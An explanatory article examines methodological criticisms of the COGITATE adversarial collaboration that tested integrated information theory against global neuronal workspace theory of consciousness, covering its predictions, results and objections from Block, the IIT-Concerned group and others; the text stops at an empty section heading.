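# Methodological criticism of the COGITATE adversarial collaboration on theories of consciousness

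## How the COGITATE experiment was designed and what it found

The COGITATE experiment compared two rival theories of how brain activity gives rise to conscious experience, integrated information theory (IIT) and global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT). Supporters of both theories designed it together and agreed in advance on what each theory predicts, an arrangement known as an adversarial collaboration. In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported brain recordings from 256 people who looked at pictures and symbols, and concluded that the data substantially challenged both theories. *Nature* published the paper in April 2025, seven years after planning began. Critics have disputed whether the experiment could tell the theories apart, and many of their objections concern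 specific design choices.

### The two theories

Giulio Tononi, a neuroscientist and psychiatrist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, built IIT from five properties that he takes to hold of every experience: it exists for the subject who has it, it has structure, it is specific, it is unified, and it has definite borders. He then asks what a physical system must be like to have these properties. A set of units, such as neurons that can fire or stay silent, has causal power over itself if the state of some units affects the state of others. A quantity called phi measures how integrated the set is, meaning how much of this power would be lost if the set were divided into separate parts. According to IIT, consciousness belongs to the set of units where phi reaches its maximum, and an experience is identical with the structure of causes and effects inside that set. On theoretical and anatomical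 grounds, IIT's proponents place the maximum mainly in the posterior cortex, the sensory regions at the back of the brain.

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed the original version of GNWT in 1988, and Stanislas Dehaene of the Collège de France later tied it to neuroscience. According to the theory, the brain processes most information unconsciously, in many specialised circuits at once. A small part of it gets through a bottleneck into a "workspace", a network of neurons with long-range connections, which broadcasts it across the brain for use in decisions and learning. For content to be conscious is for it to be broadcast in this way. Roughly a quarter of a second after an image appears, activity crosses a threshold and spreads through the workspace in a sudden burst called ignition. The prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain's outer layer, is a main hub of the network.

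Both theories have a mathematical or computational core (phi, the workspace) and an implementation, which is a further claim about which brain regions and signals realise that core. Ferrante and colleagues considered the cores hard to test directly and tested the implementations instead. They also needed auxiliary assumptions about the brain, the task and the instruments to derive measurable predictions from either theory.

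### Why researchers wanted a joint test

By the time of the experiment, consciousness research had produced a great deal of data but ruled out very few theories. More than 20 were still in serious contention, according to Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved*. In *The Consciousness Theories Studies (ConTraSt) database*, Yaron, Melloni and colleagues (2021) looked for an explanation in 412 experiments, published between 2001 and 2019, whose authors had interpreted their results in light of IIT, GNWT or two other theories. Only 15% of the experiments challenged a theory. 35% set out to test a theory's predictions, and 7% tested the predictions of more than one theory.

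In the survey's best-known result, Yaron and colleagues used a classifier, a program that learns to sort cases, to predict which theory an experiment would support from its methods alone. It was 80% accurate. Predictions based only on how often each theory wins support would be 68% accurate, so the methods added about 12 percentage points. The most informative feature was whether an experiment compared whole states of consciousness, such as waking and anaesthesia, or different contents of consciousness in people who were awake. Of the experiments that supported IIT, 79% studied states; of those that supported GNWT, 73% studied contents. Whether participants had to report what they perceived also mattered.

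This finding is somewhat weaker when the content and state studies are analysed separately. Among the content studies, Yaron and colleagues found that the recording technique predicted the favoured theory only a little better than chance (63% against 57%), and among the state studies they found no reliable effect. Each of these smaller comparisons left out one theory for lack of papers, so they cannot rule out a bias. But part of the pattern may exist because the two camps have studied different things. In either case, a single experiment whose design both camps accept beforehand would help.

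### Who did what

The Templeton World Charity Foundation paid for such an experiment. In March 2018, Dawid Potgieter of the foundation and the neuroscientist Christof Koch, a supporter of IIT, held a weekend workshop for 14 participants at the Allen Institute in Seattle. Tononi, Dehaene and Hakwan Lau attended. Lau defends higher-order theories, which hold that a perception is conscious when the brain also forms a representation of that perception. Quanta Magazine reported that the group never found predictions that would separate higher-order theories from GNWT, and left the higher-order theories to another collaboration. Lucia Melloni, Liad Mudrik and Michael Pitts, who also wrote the ConTraSt survey with a fourth researcher, took charge of the project.

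Over the following months they worked out two experiments with the theorists. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the plan, with predictions that the theories' proponents had endorsed, in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*. Tononi was keen on the first experiment, the one reported in the *Nature* paper. Dehaene preferred the second, in which a distracting video game keeps some of the images out of awareness.

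Two or three laboratories collected the data for each recording method, and teams without a commitment to either theory analysed them. The consortium's own account, ARC-COGITATE's *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, names Dehaene as the proponent of GNWT and Tononi, Koch and Melanie Boly as the proponents of IIT. Boly also led the Wisconsin site for recordings inside the skull and gave advice on methods, but other people collected that site's data and ran the analyses.

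The leaders preregistered the study before the analyses that would test the theories. They deposited the design, the predictions and the criteria for passing or failing in a dated record, which they later made public. At first they left the details of the analysis open. The teams tuned their methods on one third of the usable data from the two non-invasive techniques, added the resulting procedures to an amended preregistration, and then ran them on the other two thirds, which they had not yet examined. They had originally planned to split the data in half. The recordings from inside the skull did not go through this two-step procedure, because patients with electrodes in the skull are rare and each has them in different places.

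### One block of the task

Khalaf, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *An open-access multi-site fMRI dataset for investigating conscious visual perception*, describe the fMRI version of the experiment. Each block opens with two targets, such as a particular face and a particular object, shown side by side for five seconds. Then 17 to 19 images appear one at a time, and the participant presses a button whenever either target appears, from any angle. One to three of the images are targets. Another eight are other faces and objects, which are task-relevant because the participant has to check them against the targets. The remaining eight are letters and "false fonts" (shapes that resemble letters but belong to no alphabet), which are task-irrelevant because the participant can ignore them. In other blocks, the targets are a letter and a false font, and the faces and objects become irrelevant.

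Each of the four categories contained 20 different items. An item faced front, left or right and stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 seconds, followed by a blank for the rest of the trial. The same images' role in the task changed from block to block, so the experimenters could check whether a brain signal follows what a person sees or what the task requires. Orientation never mattered to the task, so it is a cleaner test than category of whether a signal follows what a person sees.

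All the images were easy to see. Many earlier experiments compared stimuli that people noticed with stimuli that they missed, but Ferrante and colleagues deliberately dropped this contrast. They reasoned that if a theory's predicted signal fails to appear when someone looks straight at a clear picture, the theory's defenders cannot blame a weak stimulus. In a separate experiment with a surprise memory test, they confirmed that people were conscious of the irrelevant images too.

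Three separate groups did the task:

- 120 people lay in a scanner for functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow. It shows well where activity occurs but is too slow to follow its course within a second.
- 102 people underwent magnetoencephalography (MEG), which picks up the magnetic fields of brain activity from outside the head. It follows that activity from moment to moment and locates it less precisely.
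- 34 patients with epilepsy already had electrodes in or on their brains for medical reasons. Intracranial recording of this kind is precise in both time and place, but only where a patient happens to have electrodes.

The teams recruited 256 people, but the main analyses used data from 73 people for fMRI and 65 for MEG, and most of the intracranial analyses used data from 28 to 31 patients. These numbers leave out excluded participants and the third of the data used for tuning.

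### Three predictions and their results

The theorists committed to predictions on three questions. In the table, "category-selective areas" are brain regions that respond more to one kind of image, such as faces, than to others.

| Question | IIT expected | GNWT expected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is conscious content decodable? | Best in posterior cortex; prefrontal signals add nothing | In prefrontal cortex too, whatever the task | Category in both regions; orientation clearly only in posterior cortex |
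| How does the brain maintain it? | Posterior activity lasts as long as the image | Prefrontal ignition when the image appears and again when it goes | 25 of 657 posterior electrodes tracked duration; 0 of 655 prefrontal electrodes had the onset-and-offset pattern |
| Which areas synchronize? | Category-selective areas with early visual cortex, throughout | Category-selective areas with prefrontal cortex, briefly | Neither pattern on the preregistered measure |

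Decoding means using a trained classifier to tell from brain activity what a person is being shown. To decode category, the teams trained the classifier on faces and objects in blocks where these were irrelevant to the task and tested it in blocks where they were relevant, and vice versa. With intracranial data from posterior cortex, it told faces from objects with more than 95% accuracy for about as long as the image stayed on. With data from prefrontal cortex, it reached about 70%, where guessing gives 50%, and only between roughly 0.2 and 0.4 seconds after the image appeared. With fMRI, accuracy was about 75% in posterior cortex and 60% in prefrontal cortex. So prefrontal cortex carries information about the category of what a person is looking at even when the task doesn't call for it, as GNWT requires.

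The results were different for face orientation, where guessing gives 33% accuracy. From posterior cortex, the classifier identified the direction of a face with about 95% accuracy in the intracranial data and 75% in MEG. From prefrontal cortex, it failed with both intracranial recording and fMRI. The intracranial data were five to nine times as probable if prefrontal cortex held no orientation information as if it held some. Prefrontal accuracy in MEG was 35%, just above chance, and the signal may have leaked in from regions further back. Adding prefrontal signals to posterior ones did not improve decoding, which agrees with IIT but does not count against GNWT, since a workspace need only pass on what other areas supply. Decoding was preregistered as a non-critical test for IIT, because the theory concerns information that a system has for itself, whereas a classifier measures what an outsider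 can extract.

The second prediction concerned brain activity while an image stays in view. According to IIT, the neural basis of the experience should stay active throughout. According to GNWT, the workspace ignites when the image appears, falls quiet while nothing changes, and ignites again when a blank screen replaces the image, because that is also a change in what the person experiences. Of the 657 posterior electrodes, 25 recorded activity that lasted as long as the image. Twelve of these did so for every category, mostly in early visual areas, and 13 for particular categories, mostly faces. This met the criterion for IIT, but the evidence is thin: only 8 of the 53 face-selective electrodes stayed active, while most responded briefly when the image appeared. Another analysis found that the overall pattern of posterior activity carried information about category and object identity for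 as long as IIT requires. Information about the orientation of faces faded after half a second, although the participants were still looking at them.

None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the two bursts of activity that GNWT predicts, one at stimulus onset and one at offset. Insensitive recording does not explain this well, since 123 of these electrodes responded at onset, and the same statistical model detected the onset-and-offset pattern at 10 electrodes in visual cortex. A more permissive search found one prefrontal electrode that responded at both moments, but it responded about 0.15 seconds after each, earlier than the 0.3 to 0.5 seconds the theory predicts. The MEG data on maintenance did not clearly support either theory.

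The third prediction failed for both theories on the preregistered measure, phase synchronization, a steady timing relation between the rhythms of two brain areas that researchers take as a sign of communication. IIT's supporters expected synchronization between category-selective areas and early visual cortex, at high frequencies and for as long as the experience lasted. The teams found synchronization there that was early, brief and at low frequencies, and most of it was a by-product of the response that any image sets off in both areas at once. GNWT's supporters expected brief synchronization between category-selective areas and prefrontal cortex. The intracranial data contained none in the predicted window, and in MEG it again came early and at low frequencies. The teams then tried a measure they had not preregistered, which compares how the strength of two signals rises and falls. On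 that measure, the intracranial data showed the prefrontal link at the predicted time, while the link to early visual cortex was still too short for IIT. However, only 12 electrodes sampled early visual cortex, compared with 472 in prefrontal cortex.

Ferrante and colleagues concluded that the results substantially challenged key tenets of both theories, and they did not name a winner. They gave failed predictions more weight than confirmed ones. They regarded the missing sustained synchronization as the most direct problem for IIT because, according to the theory, the state of a network, including its connectivity, specifies what a person experiences. They granted that sparse electrodes in early visual cortex might explain the null result, and urged IIT's supporters to investigate that possibility. They saw the fading of orientation information as a further difficulty for IIT. Their first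 objection to GNWT was the missing ignition at stimulus offset, since every participant plainly saw the change to a blank screen and the workspace should have registered it somehow. They also asked whether the prefrontal cortex broadcasts everything a person experiences or only abstract features such as category. If it broadcasts only abstract features, GNWT's supporters would have to redefine the role of the prefrontal cortex in the theory.

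## Did the predictions separate the two theories?

How much a passed or failed prediction counts for or against a theory depends on how likely the same result was under the rival theory. Critics of COGITATE think its predictions did poorly by this standard. Some object that the predictions left out what is essential to IIT, and others object that rival theories make the same predictions.

### Likelihood ratios

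A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favors one theory over its rival. It is the probability of the result if the first theory is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. Multiplying the odds of the first theory against the rival before the experiment by this ratio gives the odds afterwards.

The numbers in this example are invented. If a result has a probability of 0.95 under both theories, the ratio is 1 and the result doesn't change the odds, however well the experimenters measured it. Sustained synchronization in posterior cortex might instead have a probability of 0.8 under IIT and 0.4 under GNWT. For someone who starts out thinking the two theories equally likely, finding the synchronization would give a ratio of 2 and raise IIT's probability from 1/2 to 2/3. Not finding it would have a probability of 0.2 under IIT and 0.6 under GNWT, so the ratio would be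 1/3 and IIT's probability would fall to 1/4.

The philosopher Robert Chis-Ciure (2026) argues in *No Support Beyond Reach* that if one outcome would help a theory against its rival, some other outcome must hurt it, because each theory's probabilities for all the possible outcomes add up to one. If both theories assign the same probabilities, neither can gain on the other. He also points out that COGITATE had no agreed model of these probabilities. The preregistration set criteria for passing and failing, but nobody had written down how probable each result was under each theory, so the results have to be interpreted without those figures.

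### Separate tests in separate places

IIT's predictions mostly concerned the posterior cortex and GNWT's mostly the prefrontal cortex. Ferrante and colleagues chose these regions because the theories diverge most there, and set aside the parietal and higher sensory areas that are also part of GNWT's workspace. The choice made the predictions sharper, but it also meant that each theory was tested mostly in the region it emphasizes. A supporter of GNWT can accept that posterior activity lasts as long as the image and regard it as unconscious processing that supplies the workspace, while a burst of prefrontal activity can be attributed by a supporter of IIT to signals arriving from the back of the brain.

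IIT allows that the prefrontal cortex may contribute to consciousness. Its proponents think that any prefrontal region with dense, grid-like connections to posterior areas might belong to the set of units where phi is greatest, and might add something abstract or evaluative to the experience of a face. They deny only that the prefrontal cortex is necessary, and expect that people would still see faces if it were inactivated. COGITATE only recorded brain activity, so it did not test that prediction. Finding conscious content in the prefrontal cortex is therefore little evidence against IIT, while failing to find it is evidence against GNWT.

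Both theories could therefore pass the same test or fail it, and both outcomes occurred. Image category could be decoded from both regions, as each theory allowed. Both theories failed on phase synchronization. Continuing with the invented numbers, suppose that the brief prefrontal synchronization GNWT predicts has a probability of 0.8 under GNWT and 0.4 under IIT, and that the two synchronization results are independent. Its absence triples the odds of IIT over GNWT, which exactly cancels IIT's loss from the missing posterior synchronization. The odds between the two theories are then unchanged, but both have become less probable relative to any third theory that predicted neither pattern.

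Prefrontal signals did not improve decoding, a result that IIT had predicted and GNWT had allowed. The statistical evidence for it was very strong. Ferrante and colleagues found the intracranial data about 19,000 times as probable if prefrontal signals did not help to tell faces from objects as if they did. But that ratio compares two claims about decoding, not the two theories. The result was about equally probable under both theories, so it did little to separate them, although an improvement in decoding would have counted against IIT.

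The decoding of face orientation came closer to testing the theories directly against each other. GNWT required information about orientation to be present in the prefrontal cortex, while IIT did not, and the classifier mostly could not decode it there. But the preregistration classed decoding as a non-critical test for IIT, so the opposite result would have counted only weakly against IIT.

Olivia Carter, a psychologist at the University of Melbourne, sees a more basic problem: the theories address different things. If she is right, both could be true, and one would expect them to pass or fail together. Liad Mudrik, one of COGITATE's leaders, and her co-authors (2025) instead describe all theories of consciousness as trying to explain the mechanisms behind conscious experience. Many try to explain what distinguishes conscious processes from unconscious ones, and some also try to explain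 what makes one experience different from another, which researchers have treated less thoroughly. IIT is meant to explain both. The theories therefore differ in scope, but they can still conflict. For example, they disagree about whether a person needs the prefrontal cortex to see a face.

### Core and implementation

In September 2023, three months after the consortium first presented its results, an open letter called IIT pseudoscience. It had 124 signatories, according to Scientific American's *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science*. In the letter, the signatories also objected that COGITATE had not tested the fundamental aspects of the theory, as The New York Times (2025) reported.

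The group, under the name IIT-Concerned, set out its reasons in *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* (Klincewicz, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Neuroscience*. The group argues that to calculate phi for a brain, researchers would have to work out how every component constrains the system's past and future states, at every scale from quanta to brain regions and from nanoseconds to days. Researchers can do this exactly only for idealised systems with a few units, such as small grids of logic gates, so nobody can measure phi in a person looking at a face. The group concludes that the published tests of IIT, including COGITATE, do not address the theory's core claims.

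Dehaene, who represented GNWT in the collaboration, made a related complaint. Chis-Ciure reports that, in his commentary on the results, Dehaene said the experiment could not test phi or the rest of IIT's mathematics. He expressed no such reservation about GNWT and took the burst of prefrontal activity at stimulus onset as confirming it, although Ferrante and colleagues had described the cores of both theories as difficult to test directly.

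IIT's synchronization prediction, for example, depends on several assumptions outside the core theory. According to the core theory, seeing a face consists of causal relations among the units that contribute its features. IIT's proponents place those units in the posterior cortex, with the general concept of a face in higher areas and its particular contours in early visual cortex. They also assume that causal relations between these areas will probably show up as synchronized rhythms, and that these rhythms will be fast. When the experiment found no sustained synchronization, they could therefore explain the result without changing the core theory. They suggested that they might have been wrong about the frequency, and they also blamed the small number of electrodes in early visual cortex.

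Such a failure can still count against the core, though less than against the whole package. In the worked example, 0.8 was the probability of synchronization given IIT's core and all its auxiliary assumptions. If the core is true but the assumptions have only an even chance of holding, and synchronization is no more likely than under GNWT when they don't hold, the probability of synchronization given the core is 0.6, halfway between 0.8 and 0.4. The absence of synchronization then lowers the core's probability from 1 in 2 to 2 in 5, compared with 1 in 4 for the whole package. The drop is smaller still if the assumptions are less likely to hold.

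In *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?*, a reply in the same journal, Tononi, Albantakis and other proponents of IIT maintain that the theory starts from subjective experience and explains, in testable terms, why it is present and what it is like. They point to decades of conceptual, mathematical and empirical work. They see the accusation as evidence of a crisis in the dominant approach, computational functionalism, which explains consciousness by the computations a system performs. They said the letter "had much fervor and little fact", The New York Times reported.

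The experiment tests IIT's core only if the core gives some reason to expect the predictions. IIT's proponents argue that it does, because dense local connections arranged in a grid should produce high phi. Much of the posterior cortex is built this way, whereas much of the prefrontal cortex seems to be a patchwork of separate columns. They call the choice of the posterior cortex a conjecture, so even if their argument is sound, evidence about that region bears less strongly on the core. A critic who rejects the argument can conclude that the experiment tested only a hypothesis about brain regions that IIT's proponents happen to hold.

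Mudrik rejected the charge that IIT is untestable, and told reporters that the collaboration had tested the theory and falsified one of its predictions. Her opponents Klincewicz and colleagues partly concede this. They allow that a weaker version of IIT, without its starting axioms about experience, could perhaps be ordinary cognitive neuroscience, and COGITATE tested claims of roughly that kind. They also call GNWT a reasonable theory to test, because frontal and parietal areas matter for functions such as attention and working memory. They write that it would count against GNWT if someone reported being conscious of a stimulus about which this network held no information. But that is also a prediction about where in the brain something happens, so by the same standard the missing synchronization counts against IIT. The philosopher Tim Bayne argued in The Conversation's *Nobody knows how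 consciousness works* (2023) that the core of any theory of consciousness is hard to test, and that every test relies on bridging principles that somebody disputes.

### Predictions that other theories share

Joel Snyder, a psychologist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, and one of the IIT-Concerned critics, told The New York Times that other theories could have generated the same predictions, so the experiment was not a precise test of either IIT or GNWT.

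Theories of consciousness fall into families, which lends this some support. In *What does decoding from the PFC reveal about consciousness?* (2024), the philosopher Ned Block distinguishes "cognitive" theories, which tie conscious perception to thought and other cognitive access based in the prefrontal cortex, from "localist" theories, which place it in the sensory circuits that process the content. GNWT and higher-order theories are both cognitive. Like IIT, several localist theories place consciousness mainly at the back of the brain. A test of front against back can therefore favour one family without showing which theory within it is correct.

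How far this goes varies from prediction to prediction, and Ferrante and colleagues listed the overlaps themselves:

- **Content in posterior cortex (IIT).** Many theories share this one. An example is recurrent processing theory, on which a perception becomes conscious when higher visual areas send signals back to earlier ones.
- **Content in prefrontal cortex (GNWT).** Some higher-order theories share it, namely those on which the prefrontal cortex supplies the content of visual experience. Others assign it only the job of making content in visual areas conscious, and they do not need the prediction.
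- **Posterior activity that lasts as long as the image (IIT).** Some other posterior theories may share it.
- **Prefrontal ignition at onset and offset (GNWT).** This is more distinctive, though other theories could adopt it.
- **Brief synchronization with prefrontal cortex (GNWT).** Again more distinctive, with the same qualification.
- **Sustained synchronization within posterior cortex (IIT).** Ferrante and colleagues consider this more distinctive to IIT than its other two predictions. Even synchrony theory does not share it.

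The results make it hard to claim a victory for either theory. IIT met its criteria on the two predictions that it shares or may share with other theories. GNWT's main success, the decoding of category from prefrontal cortex, also fits some higher-order theories. All three of the more distinctive predictions failed on their preregistered measures.

Snyder's objection applies most strongly to successful predictions. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that IIT, GNWT and recurrent processing theory each start with a probability of 1 in 3, and that lasting posterior activity has a probability of 0.8 under IIT and recurrent processing theory and 0.4 under GNWT. Finding that activity raises the first two theories to 2 in 5 each and lowers GNWT to 1 in 5. The result favors IIT over GNWT, the rival it was tested against, but not over recurrent processing theory. A failed prediction counts against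 every theory that made it, so overlap only increases the number of theories challenged. Ferrante and colleagues accordingly count the missing orientation information in the prefrontal cortex as a challenge to the higher-order theories that predicted it there.

### Pointers instead of copies

That last challenge assumes that GNWT needs the prefrontal cortex to hold a copy of what a person sees. Block argues that a pointer would be enough. In a computer, a pointer is a memory register that contains the address of another register. It holds none of the content itself, but a program can follow the address to retrieve it. Some higher-order theorists, including Lau, already think the prefrontal cortex works this way, monitoring and redirecting information in the sensory areas without duplicating it.

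Block proposes the same change for GNWT. In the usual account, groups of neurons in posterior visual areas compete, and the winner ignites a larger coalition that reaches the prefrontal and parietal cortex. The activity ignited there could be a pointer to the winning content. Systems for speech, reasoning and decision would use the pointer to retrieve the details from the visual areas. The content would be globally available, as GNWT requires, but a classifier trained on prefrontal signals might fail to detect it.

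The successful decoding of category does not rule this out. Block suggests that the prefrontal cortex might copy abstract contents, such as "red" or "rectangle", and use pointers for the exact shade or shape. This mixture would fit the COGITATE results, because category could be decoded from the prefrontal cortex and orientation mostly could not. Block mentions other possibilities, including that people are more interested in faces than in the direction the faces are turned. He also doubts, for separate reasons, that successful decoding reflects perception at all.

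The proposal makes the orientation result less informative. If a failure to decode orientation has a probability of 0.8 under IIT and 0.2 under a version of GNWT that requires copies, the failure favours IIT by 4 to 1. If a version with pointers gives it a probability of 0.7, the likelihood ratio falls to about 1.1. These numbers are also invented, but they illustrate how much depends on which version of GNWT was tested. On that question, the record favours the consortium, because Dehaene helped develop the predictions and endorsed criteria that required both category and orientation to be decodable. The failure therefore counts against that version, even if a better one was available.

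Pointer theories also have difficulties, and Block describes two. One comes from experiments in which people fail to notice that the edges of a scene have lost their colour or normal form. Some higher-order theorists explain this by saying that the prefrontal cortex represents a normal scene while the visual areas represent the altered one. A pointer has no visual content, so it cannot represent a normal scene. Another possible explanation, however, is that people simply fail to apply concepts to the edges.

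The other difficulty is that when surgeons electrically stimulate the prefrontal cortex of awake patients, what the patients see generally does not change. If experience depended on prefrontal pointers, one might expect disturbing a pointer to degrade the image or direct the patient to a different one. Defenders reply that prefrontal representations are widely distributed, so they may be hard to disrupt from one spot, and that stimulation might interfere with a patient's ability to report a change. Block himself advises caution about a null result.

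The pointer version of GNWT also does little to explain the theory's larger problem, the missing burst of prefrontal activity when an image disappears. A workspace that holds only pointers would still have to replace one pointer with another, so the prediction fails for this version too, unless the replacement produces no measurable burst.

### How central were the predictions?

A failed prediction does little damage to a theory if the prediction is peripheral to it. The philosopher Niccolò Negro judged in 2024 that all three COGITATE predictions were "quite peripheral", as Chis-Ciure reports. They are claims about neurons, and each relies on many auxiliary assumptions specific to the implementation.

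Two years later, Negro and several colleagues reached an apparently opposite conclusion about one of them. They mapped IIT as a network in which each point is a claim or a prediction and each arrow shows that one holds because of another. They then measured each point's centrality using several methods, including PageRank, which gives a point a high score if other high-scoring points support it. Content-specific posterior synchronization scored 0.049, the highest of any neural prediction in the network, and they inferred that it was the most important one to target.

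The two assessments are compatible, because a claim can rank first among the neural predictions without being near the theory's core. Negro and his colleagues also acknowledge that their map leaves out some auxiliary assumptions and that the scores depend on how one reconstructs the theory. Assumptions of the kind they omitted had led Negro to call the predictions peripheral. His two judgments suggest that COGITATE tested the right neural prediction for IIT, but that this prediction was still some way from the theory's core.

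In the introduction to the consortium's paper, Ferrante and colleagues acknowledged that theorists could respond to bad results by changing a theory's implementation and keeping its core, and that other theories with a similar biological basis might share some of the predictions. They regard both limits as inherent in testing proposals about the neural mechanisms of consciousness. But they argue that the failures are informative even where the successes are not, because each theory had to pass a demanding combination of tests under conditions its own supporters had approved. Melloni and colleagues had published the contrasting predictions in February 2023, four months before the results became public.

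This is a good answer to the charge that the experiment tested nothing. It is a weaker answer to Snyder, because the overlap remains even though the experimenters announced it in advance. But a defender who now says that posterior synchronization was never essential to IIT, or that the workspace need not respond when an image disappears, is rejecting a prediction that the theory's leading proponents endorsed, and needs to explain what the revised theory predicts instead.

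## Did the images and measurements give both theories a fair test?

A prediction can fail because the theory is wrong or because the experiment missed the predicted signal. Supporters of each theory blamed some of its failed predictions on the recordings or on what the participants were experiencing. Other critics doubt that the successful predictions had much to do with consciousness.

### Only visible images

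In the traditional experiment on conscious perception, researchers show an image so faintly or briefly that people notice it on some trials and miss it on others. Because the image is the same each time, differences in brain activity between the two kinds of trial can reflect consciousness, but they can also reflect the decisions people make about an image they notice, their memory of it and their report of it. Block has argued since the 1990s that researchers who presented early evidence for the prefrontal cortex's role in consciousness had not separated consciousness from the processes behind reporting it.

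The first COGITATE experiment used images that were irrelevant to the participants' task, which reduces the influence of decisions and reports, but it had no unseen images for comparison. The second experiment would include them by showing images while participants play a video game, because people absorbed in a game can overlook an image in plain view.

Tononi's preference for the first experiment and Dehaene's for the second fit their theories. IIT is meant to explain what an experience is like, and its proponents welcomed an experiment that varied the content and duration of what people saw. GNWT is strongest on the difference between noticing something and missing it. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige, 2026), a review of how researchers test theories of consciousness, describes two of GNWT's best findings. When two targets follow each other quickly, people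 tend either to see the second or to miss it, with little in between. Late brain activity also rises sharply at the point where a masked image becomes visible.

The Cogitate Consortium has not yet published a full account of the second experiment, and its *Publications* page listed no results paper for it in September 2026. *Two stages of processing for visual awareness*, a poster that Pitts, Belonosov and colleagues presented at a conference in March 2026, reported identifying two such stages in a video-game experiment of this kind. The published verdict on the two theories therefore rests on the experiment that Tononi preferred.

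The main objection to using only visible images is that the recorded activity may reflect processing of the stimulus rather than experience of it. Block points out that researchers have decoded both conscious and unconscious content from posterior visual areas, even in anaesthetised animals. The classifier's high accuracy there is therefore expected whether or not experience arises in those areas. IIT's proponents accept that posterior areas can be active during deep sleep or anaesthesia. They hold that this activity supports experience only while the brain's physiology keeps phi high, but COGITATE tested only people who were awake. GNWT has a similar problem, because one group decoded pictures from the prefrontal cortex just 0.06 seconds after they appeared, and Block thinks those early signals were unconscious.

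Ferrante and colleagues reply that they were trying to falsify the two theories, not to discover which brain activity produces consciousness. If a theory holds that some mechanism is necessary for consciousness, the mechanism has to operate whenever someone is conscious of something, so a clearly seen image is enough to test that claim.

The reply holds for the failed predictions but is weak for the successful ones, because a mechanism can be present without being what makes the image conscious. The objection therefore weakens IIT's two successes and GNWT's success in decoding category. It does not explain the missing prefrontal burst at stimulus offset or the missing synchronization. A clear image ensures a strong stimulus, but electrodes in the wrong place will still miss the response.

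### How long did the experience last?

The missing burst at offset counts against GNWT only if participants were still experiencing the image when it disappeared. Chis-Ciure reports that Dehaene questioned, after the results were in, whether participants had experienced each image for its full duration.

Mind-wandering is one way experience could end early. A participant might recognise a letter within a few hundred milliseconds, see that it is irrelevant and start thinking about something else. The workspace would then be occupied when the screen went blank, so the change might never enter it. The new thought could also cause a burst, but at a different moment on each trial, so an average over trials would hide it. Mind-wandering is plausible here because the MEG version had 1,440 trials and the intracranial version 720, an image's duration never mattered to the task, and the main analyses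 of this prediction used the task-irrelevant images.

All parties had accepted an assumption that Chis-Ciure describes in two ways: that participants consciously perceived every image whatever the task, and that they experienced each one for as long as it was shown. The separate experiment with a surprise memory test supports the first claim but doesn't establish the second, because someone who noticed a face for a third of a second could still recognise it later.

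Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige agree with the consortium that insensitive measurement cannot explain the missing prefrontal burst, because the measurements did detect offset responses in visual areas. But a supporter of GNWT can accept this and classify the visual responses as unconscious.

The task-relevant images provide a better check, because participants had to compare them with the targets. Ferrante and colleagues found that prefrontal information about category was stronger and lasted longer for these images, but did not return at offset. Participants' minds could still have wandered, because they could dismiss a non-target before it disappeared. In one MEG analysis, the onset-and-offset pattern did appear in a frontal region, the anterior cingulate cortex. But that result depended on the analysis settings, and the signal may have leaked in from regions further back in the brain.

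Dropping the assumption would also create a problem for GNWT. Block notes that three laboratories, including COGITATE, found only a few hundred milliseconds of prefrontal or parietal activity while people looked attentively at an image for up to a second and a half. Some researchers have therefore considered whether people are conscious of the image for only that long, even though they report seeing it the whole time. Supporters of prefrontal theories have usually treated such reports as the best evidence of what a person experiences. If a missing prefrontal signal were enough to reject the report, an experiment like this one could never count against GNWT.

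A shorter experience would change IIT's results too. Posterior activity lasted as long as the image, so it would have outlasted the experience, turning one of IIT's successes into a difficulty. But two of IIT's difficulties would shrink, because information about orientation faded after half a second and synchronization ended within 0.75 seconds, both of which might match a brief experience. IIT's proponents offered a different explanation based on tiny eye movements, which seemed to become more frequent after the first half-second. These could have shifted the image slightly on the retina, so that different neurons in early visual cortex took over. COGITATE did not ask participants on each trial how long they had experienced the image, so its data cannot distinguish between these accounts.

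### Thoughts that follow perception

Block has a separate objection to GNWT's main success, the decoding of category from prefrontal cortex. Someone who sees a face may automatically think of it as a face, and the classifier may be picking up this thought instead of the perception. He calls this the "bored monkey" problem, after experiments in which monkeys watched moving gratings without any task. With nothing else to do, the monkeys may have noticed which way the gratings moved.

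His main evidence is an experiment by Claire Sergent and her colleagues, who played French vowels hidden in noise and recorded electrical activity from the scalp. In some sessions people had to identify the vowels. Between about 0.25 and 0.7 seconds after a vowel, widespread activity either occurred or did not, with few cases in between, and it predicted whether people reported hearing the vowel. In other sessions the vowels were irrelevant, and the experimenters sometimes asked people what was on their minds. Only 19% of the answers were "the sound", and only 33% even when the vowels were clearest. People tended to give this answer when the widespread activity, which included part of the prefrontal cortex, had followed the vowel.

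Block infers that the activity may reflect thinking about the sound rather than hearing it. He adds that at some noise levels people could identify about 95% of the vowels when asked to, yet rarely said the sound was on their minds when it was irrelevant. They may have heard it in the background without the widespread activity. This is uncertain, because people who can identify a sound when listening for it may not hear it when occupied with something else. Block grants that such reports can mislead.

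The task-irrelevant images in COGITATE rule out some alternative explanations of the prefrontal signal. The classifier worked across blocks with different tasks, so the signal cannot consist only of preparing a button press or comparing an image with a target. But a spontaneous thought such as "that's a face" could occur in both kinds of block, and Ferrante and colleagues concede that they cannot completely rule out residual engagement with category. They can rule out task effects more confidently for orientation and duration, which were never relevant to the task.

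GNWT's decoding predictions held for the feature that participants had most reason to think about, but largely failed for features they could always ignore. Both Block's account and a version of GNWT in which the prefrontal cortex broadcasts only abstract content fit this pattern, so the decoding result does little to distinguish them.

A supporter of GNWT could also reply that automatic thoughts of this kind are part of conscious experience. Block thinks this position needs an argument. He gives the example of a lecturer who is painfully aware of the noise from a garbage truck outside while thinking about how to answer a question. If he is right, participants whose minds wandered could have kept seeing the image, and mind-wandering would not explain the missing offset burst.

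### Where the regions begin and end

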